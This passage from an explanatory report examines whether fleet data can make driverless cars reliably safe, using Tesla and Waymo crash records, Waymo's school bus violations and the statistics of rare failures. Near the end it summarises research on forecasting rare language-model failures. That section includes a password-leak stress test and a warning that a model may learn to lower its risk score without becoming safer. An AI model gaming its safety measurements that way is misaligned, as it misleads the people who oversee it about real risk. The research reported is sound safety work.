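| The kinds of object | A dog, for a model that has no category for dogs | Detecting that the object is unfamiliar and acting cautiously |
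| How common each situation is | A hospital with a different mix of patients | Training for a range of possible mixes |

Ferreira and colleagues write that a backup sensor can't deal with changes in how objects look. That seems too strong for a car that only needs to avoid the overturned truck, since a lidar can detect that something solid is in the way without recognising it. A backup helps less if the car has to predict what the object will do next.

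More old data may not help. For example, ten times as many recordings from the same summer would still show few, if any, winter coats. The developer needs recent data from the places where the system will operate, and someone has to keep collecting it.

Until those data arrive, the system has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. The National Academies committee explains that this can fail because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. If every truck in the training data stood upright, the network may never have learned to represent which way up a truck is, so its internal description of an overturned truck could look ordinary. Training on more varied data helps, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter later. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always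 safe, so they recommend judging a monitor by how many of the model's wrong outputs it catches.

### Fixes that break something else

New data does not help until the developer retrains the model on it, and retraining can undo earlier progress. An update that helps the model recognise fallen riders, for example, may make it worse at recognising cyclists.

A small risk for each hazard can stop progress altogether. Suppose that a car handles *H* types of hazard, that each update teaches it *k* more, and that the update makes it lose each old one with probability *b*. Gains and losses balance when

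H = k / b

If each update taught the car to handle 50 new types and had a 0.5% chance of losing each old one, the car would never handle more than about 10,000 types, however large the archive grew. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published a value of *b* for a driving system.

The best defence is to keep clips of every old hazard, include them in each round of training and test the new model on them before release. If these tests caught 90% of the losses and the developer could correct them, the limit would rise tenfold. But if the new model fails on 5% of encounters with an old hazard, testers need 59 independent clips of that hazard for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The fleet may not have that many clips of a very rare hazard.

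A different training method, such as one that changes only part of the network, could also help, as could a separate safety check that engineers can correct without retraining. Data selection helps to the extent that it keeps old hazards in the data, but better labels and extra sensors don't address this problem directly.

### The steady arrival of new hazards

A developer who fixed every known hazard without breaking anything would still face new ones. Because roads are an open world, the National Academies committee considers it a requirement to keep detecting hazards, collecting data and retraining.

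Suppose 100 new types of hazard appear each year, each of which a car meets once in a billion miles, and that the developer takes half a year to find and fix each one. About 50 are then open at any time. If the car fails whenever it meets one, they add

50 × 10⁻⁹ = 5 × 10⁻⁸

failures per mile, or five per 100 million miles. At 30 mph that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. These hazards alone would take the car over the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour that applied when a backup caught 99% of the model's failures. The size of the archive doesn't appear in the calculation, because recordings from before a hazard existed contain no examples of it.

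The half-year has two parts, the wait until a car first meets the hazard and the time needed to fix it. A fleet that drives *M* miles a year meets a hazard of probability *p* per mile after 1/(pM) years on average. If λ new types appear each year and each fix takes *F* years, the added failure rate is

λp × (1/(pM) + F) = λ/M + λpF

With 10 billion miles a year, the wait is 0.1 years, which leaves 0.4 years for the fix. The table shows what happens if one or more of the assumptions change:

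| Change | Average time a hazard stays open | Added failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 years | 5 |
| Ten times as many old recordings | 0.5 years | 5 |
| Ten times as many miles driven each year | 0.41 years | 4.1 |
| Fixes take a quarter of the time | 0.2 years | 2 |
| Ten times the miles, and fixes in a quarter of the time | 0.11 years | 1.1 |
| The network needs 100 real examples of each hazard | 10.4 years | 104 |
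| The car handles 90% of new types without training | 0.5 years for the rest | 0.5 |

A larger fleet collects examples of a new hazard sooner, and a faster loop shortens the time needed to fix the failure, but neither changes how many new hazards appear or how often a car meets each one. A fleet that grows by moving into new cities may meet more new types per year. In this example, faster fixes help more than extra miles unless the network needs many examples of each hazard. Most of the delay then comes from waiting for those examples, and realistic simulated ones would save years.

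The term λ/M would remain even if fixes took no time, because a car has to meet each hazard once before the developer learns of it. With 100 new hazard types and 10 billion miles driven a year, the term equals one failure per 100 million miles, however rare each hazard is. A supervising driver may prevent a crash at the first encounter, but a fleet without drivers has no such protection.

Nobody seems to have measured how many new types of hazard appear on roads each year, so the true figure could be far from five per 100 million miles. Developers can also prepare for a hazard before first encountering it. A manufacturer usually announces a new vehicle before selling it, which gives developers time to photograph or simulate it. Koopman urges companies to prepare in this way for events they expect but have not yet experienced, including hurricanes and earthquakes.

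## What have the largest driving fleets achieved?

Tesla and Waymo offer the closest thing to a real-world test of whether more data makes driving software reliable. By May 2026, Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its software engaged, while supervising it. By the end of June, Waymo's taxis had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Tesla was far behind in driverless service despite having about 37 times Waymo's mileage, which is the opposite of what we would expect if mileage mattered most. But the companies differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about the value of data.

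### Tesla after 10 billion miles

Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. He didn't say how safe the cars would then be, so no crash record could confirm or refute his figure. Tesla passed 10 billion miles four months later, but its customers still use a version called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

The driverless taxi service provides more direct evidence. On 22 July 2026 Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026). Even if "notable" covers every crash, that distance is too short to show much. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers. At that rate,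 human drivers would average about 1.5 crashes in 380,000 miles and have about a one in five chance of having none.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that it wasn't clear whether the total included supervised rides, or testing before paid rides began. The service started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars and now has more than 1,300 vehicles, by an outside count. It has grown much faster than Waymo's, which took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles. But we can't calculate a failure rate from mileage without crash counts.

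The crash rate of Tesla's customers can't fill this gap, because it measures the software and the driver together. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the mistake doesn't show up in the crash rate. Customers also choose when to use the software. If they switch it on mainly on motorways, where there are few pedestrians and no junctions, its crash rate will look better than that of people driving on all kinds of road.

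### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo publishes crash counts for its driverless cars and compares them with estimates for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) explains the method and applies it to the first 56.7 million driverless miles. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports companies must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it combines police crash records with state estimates of miles driven, and matches the vehicle types, road types and places to Waymo's.

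The latest analysis covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer). The table below shows the approximate counts these figures imply. The last column assumes an average speed of 30 mph, as before.

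| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's rate per mile | Waymo's rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 1 in 1.5 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 1 in 3.5 million | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 1 in 90 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The crash types overlap because a serious crash usually sets off an airbag. Because there were only about three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, and whether any fleet has driven far enough to measure them is a separate question.

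These rates also include crashes that other people caused, so they don't measure how often Waymo's software fails. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes over several months, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, a mechanical failure. The software therefore probably causes crashes at a rate well below those in the table. But the rates leave out dangerous errors that don't lead to a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are crossing.

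An earlier version of Waymo's safety page describes the human estimates as benchmarks for surface streets, which would leave out freeways. The totals combine many versions of the software, and Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a good record on old versions is questionable evidence about the current one.

Researchers outside Waymo have reached a conclusion similar to the company's own. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, 68% below the institute's figure for human drivers. Austin was an exception, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The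 size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but only a large error could explain all of it.

### Did crash rates fall as mileage grew?

Waymo has published this comparison several times as its mileage grew. The first row below comes from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, the second from Understanding AI, the third from Waymo, and the fourth from Waymo (2026).

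| Driverless miles so far | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 73% | 84% | Not given |
| 96 million | 80% | 79% | Not given |
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Between the first and last rows, mileage grew twelvefold and Waymo's injury crash rate fell from 27% of the human rate to 18%. If this followed a power law, the exponent would be about 0.16, and reducing the crash rate tenfold would take more than a million times as many miles. Most of the improvement came early, and the percentage has barely changed since 96 million miles.

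Each row is a running total, however, so it averages good recent driving with everything before it. For airbag crashes, the counts let us roughly separate earlier and later driving. Waymo had 34 of these crashes in its first 96 million miles, or 0.35 per million, and about 44 in the next 175 million, or 0.25 per million. The rate fell by nearly 30%, but chance would produce a difference this large more than one time in ten even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

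Serious crashes may have become rarer too. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 45 fewer of these crashes than expected, which implies that about three occurred. The figures at 271 million miles also imply about three, so Waymo apparently had no serious crash in the last 51 million miles. Even if its crash rate had not changed, there was about a 50% chance of that.

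The curve might flatten even if the software kept improving. If other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes, better software can prevent only some of them. Waymo also moved into new cities, and the driverless miles in these reports differ from its training data, which includes supervised driving and simulation. The record therefore can't show how fast the software's failures fell with data. Waymo did achieve low crash rates while its mileage grew quickly, but the record doesn't show the steep fall that a safety target far below human crash rates would require.

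### Why the comparison cannot isolate data

Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, whereas Tesla's driver-assistance software relies only on cameras. The extra sensors could make up for a lot of missing data. In tests by Cao and colleagues, adding a lidar detector to a camera detector reduced missed nearby objects 3.6-fold. If a camera system's misses fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.4 and no floor, it would need about 25 times as much data to achieve the same reduction. These were research detectors, so the figure is only an illustration, but it is close to the 37-fold difference in mileage between the companies.

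Waymo's cars also combine detailed maps with their sensor data, which helps when visibility is poor and lets them use more of their computing power on anything new. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, for example, the car doesn't have to detect it behind a tree. Waymo's validation layer and remote assistants add further protection. The company says its software also drives tens of billions of simulated miles, so road miles alone greatly understate its training experience.

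The companies also operate under different conditions. Tesla's customers use its software wherever they like while supervising it, whereas Waymo's cars drive without a human driver in areas the company chose and prepared. Most of Tesla's robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, where Kothari notes that autonomous vehicles face fewer restrictions than in other states. A permissive law may let a company start driverless service sooner, regardless of what its software has learned.

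The comparison between Tesla and Waymo is evidence against treating fleet mileage as the main requirement. Waymo has far less mileage but a much longer driverless record, which it built with other safeguards that Tesla's cars lack. The comparison doesn't prove that Tesla's 10 billion miles of data are of little use, or that Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are enough.

### The school buses of Austin

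In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. These stops are common. The school district in Austin, Texas, alone has 519 buses, all with cameras that record vehicles passing illegally.

Austin's school district recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

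Federal regulators became involved because of a similar case in Atlanta. On 22 September a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about 2 million a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been other such incidents.

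Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

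The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses carry children. Waymo refused because it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In December the district tried to help by providing seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. *WIRED*, as quoted in Briefly's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop*, called it a "data collection" event and dated it to mid-December. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that it took place in early December. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the director said.

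By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* reports that a car passed a bus on 19 January as children waited to cross. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation on 23 January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another car passed an Austin bus on 25 March.

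On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the correction had worked. The query does not establish that it failed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the update. NHTSA kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

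### Why did the violations continue?

The update may have helped without eliminating the problem. In Austin, cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November, and about 0.6 a week from then until mid-January. Some of that drop was due to the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, when the buses weren't running. NHTSA found that most incidents came after the update, but that period was much longer and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled, so there could be more incidents even if each encounter with a bus had become safer.

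The absence of citations since March is more encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and districts without cameras on their buses may miss violations. The rate of violations per encounter would be more informative than a count of citations, but Waymo would have to disclose how often its cars meet a stopped school bus.

The original fault probably didn't come from a lack of examples. By Waymo's account, the cars had recognised the bus and were yielding to it, but then made the wrong decision because an update elsewhere in the software had broken something that used to work. School buses are a common hazard, so Waymo's developers should have had plenty of old cases to test the update on.

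Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covers every violation, because he writes that in many of the videos the car didn't visibly stop or even slow down. The explanation concerns cars that were already yielding. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin and Atlanta schools recorded 25 violations between them. Some violations may therefore have had another cause, such as failing to recognise the lights or the stop arm. Better training data could help with such recognition failures.

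In at least one case, the direct cause of the mistake was human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. More training might have made the car confident enough not to ask.

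The session in the parking lot was also too small to show much about the value of collecting data. Four hours of filming yields many images, but these showed only seven buses, all in the same place and without children running to catch them. If the software failed on 5% of buses, a test with seven would have had only a 30% chance of revealing a failure. The first violations came within weeks, perhaps before Waymo had trained on the recordings and released a new version. The session may have targeted the wrong problem. Waymo said it collected "various light patterns and conditions", which could help a car recognise active signals but wouldn't stop the software from treating the car as being in the way.

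It is hard to say how badly the cars performed compared with people. Koopman notes that 24 violations by about 200 cars in Austin is equivalent to 12% of the fleet, while he puts the share of human drivers caught at roughly 1%. But a robotaxi drives much further than a private car. NHTSA's estimates of about 2,000 vehicles and 2 million miles a week imply 1,000 miles per car each week, over four times what a typical driver covers. Per mile, the difference would shrink from twelvefold to about threefold, which would still be worse than human drivers at a task where the right action is to stay still.

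Koopman also points out that about 98% of the drivers ticketed that semester did not receive a second ticket. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, since all its cars share the same software and one fault can produce many tickets. But shared software should also be an advantage, because one successful correction reaches every car. Koopman argues that until Waymo had such a correction, it should have treated stopped school buses as outside the cars' operating domain and avoided them. The company could have planned around bus routes and school hours without collecting more data.

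### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo did narrow its operating domain after a different failure. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company recalled the cars in June 2026 because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

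Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these events and was still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

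The second recall concerned police officers directing traffic. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view and the car had a collision. The car apparently needed to keep obeying an officer it could no longer see. Cars may have recorded thousands of officers giving hand signals but few who disappear behind a passing lorry, so this looks more like a rare combination of events that targeted data could help with. Waymo had already installed a correction by 6 November.

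Construction zones, by contrast, are a familiar problem, and construction was one of the 11 categories Waymo used when it searched its driving logs for difficult scenes. Knowing about the hazard and looking for examples of it did not prevent a related failure five months later. The November closures may have differed from the ramps that led to the June recall, though, and Waymo described the circumstances as unusual. The 11 events can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of freeway miles the cars drove or closures they encountered. Staying off freeways removed the risk immediately but made the taxi service less useful.

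## Could anyone show that the target had been reached?

A car's software might already fail less than once in 100 million hours without anyone being able to tell. Its developer would see year after year without a failure, but so would the developer of a system that fails ten times as often. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) therefore treats achieving a very low failure rate and gaining confidence in it as separate problems.

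The aviation target, for example, is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met that target for 30 years, the chance of even one failure would be about 10%. Passengers could reasonably ask for that much safety. But a fleet with three times the permitted failure rate would probably also retire without a failure, so no one could tell from its record that it had missed the target.

### The rule of three

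Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, where a trial may be an hour, a mile or a demand. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

If *p* were any higher, a test without failures would have been less than 5% likely. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and three raise it to about 7.8/n.

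| Target, in failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Miles at 30 mph | Time for 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 900,000 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 90 million | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 9 billion | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 90 billion | 820 years |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

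A fleet that only matched human drivers would almost certainly fail this test, because it would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet ten times safer would have about a 74% chance of passing. Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are far more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show that the cars did no worse than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

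All these figures assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies what happens when one failure makes the next more or less likely. If failures come in runs of ten, for example, there are a tenth as many runs as failures, and a test with no failures supports a limit of only about 30/n. A thousand cars in the same city on the same dry evening provide much less evidence than a thousand cars in different places and weather.

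### The classic arguments

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

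Extrapolating from the failures engineers have already fixed would not avoid impractically long testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Engineers also could not rely on a backup without testing its independence. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

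Computing power has weakened one part of this argument. A million simulators running in parallel could cover the 10 billion hours in just over a year. But the simulated hours would have to contain the same hazards as real ones, in the same proportions, and the software would have to respond to them as it would in real use.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without a failure is

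t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. An observer must see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of a billion more. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more must have expected about a million hours before testing began.

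### What retraining does to the evidence

These calculations also assume that the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, so even a long clean record doesn't guarantee that the corrected version is as good as the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires road testing on the same software version that the reliability claim covers, with at least some new testing for every version.

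If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new model every eight weeks, each version covers only 32 million miles. At 30 mph, driving that far without a failure supports an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Even if the fleet drove for decades, no version's own record would support a much lower limit.

The old evidence still has some value if updates rarely make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its track record: after *n* successes and no failures, and with no prior opinion, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company has released 50 updates without introducing a serious fault, the next one therefore has a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%, of introducing one. If such a fault causes one dangerous failure per million miles, then before any testing the update adds an expected 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures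 per mile. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, sixty times a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

About 3 million failure-free miles would make it unlikely that the updated system has a fault that appears once in a million miles. Ruling out a fault that appears once in 100 million miles with the same confidence would take about 300 million miles. Retesting can therefore catch a badly broken update fairly quickly, but it can't restore confidence in an extremely low failure rate before the next update arrives.

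### Why training data can't double as test data

Suppose a detector misses 40 of the 1,000 fallen riders in a test, and its developers add the clips of those 40 to the training data. The next version may detect all 1,000 because it has learned those particular clips. Its perfect score would then be weak evidence that it can detect riders it hasn't seen.

Developers can spoil a test by using it to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on it. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit the test is meant to rule out. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developers will choose that one. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance, but the chosen version's score will still tend to overstate its reliability.

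The collection loop constantly creates this problem. The miles that a version drives are fair evidence about that version, because it wasn't trained on them. Once the developer uses the failures from those miles to train the next version, the miles are no longer an independent test of the new version. The developer has to set some rare events aside for testing only, which leaves fewer for training. If a fleet has recorded a hazard ten times and the developer keeps all ten clips for testing, the model has no real examples to learn from, and a perfect score shows only that it fails on less than about 26% of such cases.

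### Starting with evidence from elsewhere

A developer usually knows more about a car than its road record shows. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to driverless cars, combines this knowledge with a record of failure-free driving. An assessor states only a few beliefs, mainly the probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method fills in the remaining details in whichever way gives the least support to the claim.

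When testing finds no failures, the worst case is that the car either just meets the goal or is barely unacceptable, with a failure rate slightly above the required limit *p*. To reach confidence *c* that the rate is within the limit, the fleet then needs about

n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

failure-free miles. Suppose the limit is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the goal is a hundred times lower, and the required confidence is 95%. The formula gives:

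| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 90% sure before testing therefore needs only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while one who is only 50% sure needs nearly all of them. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test miles, because the prior belief alone supplies the required confidence.

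Being 90% sure of the goal means being 90% sure that all the rare hazards together cause no more than one death in about 9 billion miles. The 2020 paper suggests that failure-free simulation would strengthen this belief, but a simulator may leave out those hazards. The method also helps little when the target is much lower. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would still take the fleet about 75 million failure-free hours, or over 2 billion miles, even with the same 90% confidence in a goal a hundred times lower.

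### Weighting tests by how often situations occur

The operational profile is the probability of each input in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, define a classifier's failure rate as the total probability, under this profile, of the inputs it gets wrong. To estimate this rate, they divide the inputs into small cells, estimate the share of each cell that the classifier gets wrong, and add up these shares, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

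In real image collections, pictures with different correct labels usually have pixel values far enough apart that a small cell contains only one correct answer. The computer can then test many slight variations of a recorded image without anyone labelling them. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tried a later version of this method on simulated underwater robots and a real ground vehicle.

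These variations are all close to something a camera has already recorded, so the method has to assume that the recordings include rare situations. Suppose the tested cells cover 99.99% of what a car encounters, and the model makes no mistakes in them. A cautious tester would still have to count the other 0.01% as possible failures, and so could not claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 inputs. The estimated profile is also least certain for rare situations, because it is based on so few examples of them.

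Another approach is to measure the parts of a system and calculate how their errors combine. Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for the attempt to prove safety by driving the finished car. BMW instead collected data on individual components and simulated the hazardous scenarios, which takes much less data but requires engineers to understand how component failures are related. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, did something similar for automatic braking. They put confidence intervals on the detector's error rates and calculated the lowest probability of safe braking consistent with those intervals. They proved that, with high probability, this figure does not overstate the true probability. But the intervals come from labelled data, so they are a poor guide to conditions missing from those data.

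### Making dangerous encounters more common

In a simulator, testers can create a hazard instead of waiting for one. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once per million miles, and the car fails to stop in one such encounter in 1,000. The car then fails once per billion miles, so seeing 100 failures on the road would take about 100 billion miles. In a simulator, where every run can include the encounter, testers would see about 100 failures in 100,000 runs. Multiplying the observed failure rate by how often the encounter happens on real roads, once per million miles, gives an estimate of failures per mile that is probably accurate to within about 20%.

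This is importance sampling, the weighting that also corrects the results of an enriched test set, and it has the same limits. The estimate leaves out any hazard that the simulator never produces, and testers still have to learn from real driving how often pedestrians step out. If the simulated pedestrian is easier to detect than a real one, more simulation will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. If the simulator produces a hazard too rarely, the estimate will look reassuring in most runs, then jump when a single failure with a very large weight appears.

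### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers could also measure how close the system comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for language models that might give dangerous instructions. For each question, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which can be informative even if the model has never actually given one. They converted this probability into a score ψ and assumed that, among the highest scores,

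log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of questions scoring above ψ. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the worst question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when such forecasts go wrong. They are accurate only if the tail continues along the same line and the small sample includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. When Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

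They then trained models to make the forecasts more accurate. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective at making it leak the password, so a sample of 44 usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. Without safeguards, however, one model's forecasts improved while its highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

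For a car, the score might be how little time remained before a collision in each encounter. This could work for late braking, where many slightly late stops precede a crash. It would work badly for a fallen rider whom the detector doesn't recognise at all, because the car may have comfortable margins in every recorded encounter and then drive into the first such rider it meets. Schwarzer and Niekum's training doesn't remove this difficulty, because they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training.

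*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates in a different way, by making a language model's failures more common and then working back to the original rate. The estimate becomes less certain the further it extrapolates, and the published error bands don't account for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line. In one case, a direct check found eight failures in 100,000 attempts, which is rare for a language model but far more frequent than the failures that matter most in a car.

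### Which targets are within reach

The table is calculated for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's recent pace, at an average of 30 mph. The waiting times are how long that fleet would have to drive without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it had reached the target.

| Claim | Miles needed | Time needed | Can a fleet show it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more injuries than human drivers | 4 million | 1 week | Yes |
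| No more deaths than human drivers, at 1.02 per 100 million miles | 294 million | 17 months | Perhaps, by combining many software versions |
| A tenth as many deaths | 2.9 billion | 14 years | No |
| No more than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | 90 million | 5 months | Only if the software stays the same and testers notice every failure |
| No more than 10⁻⁸ per hour | 9 billion | 43 years | No |
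| No more than 10⁻⁹ per hour | 90 billion | 430 years | No |

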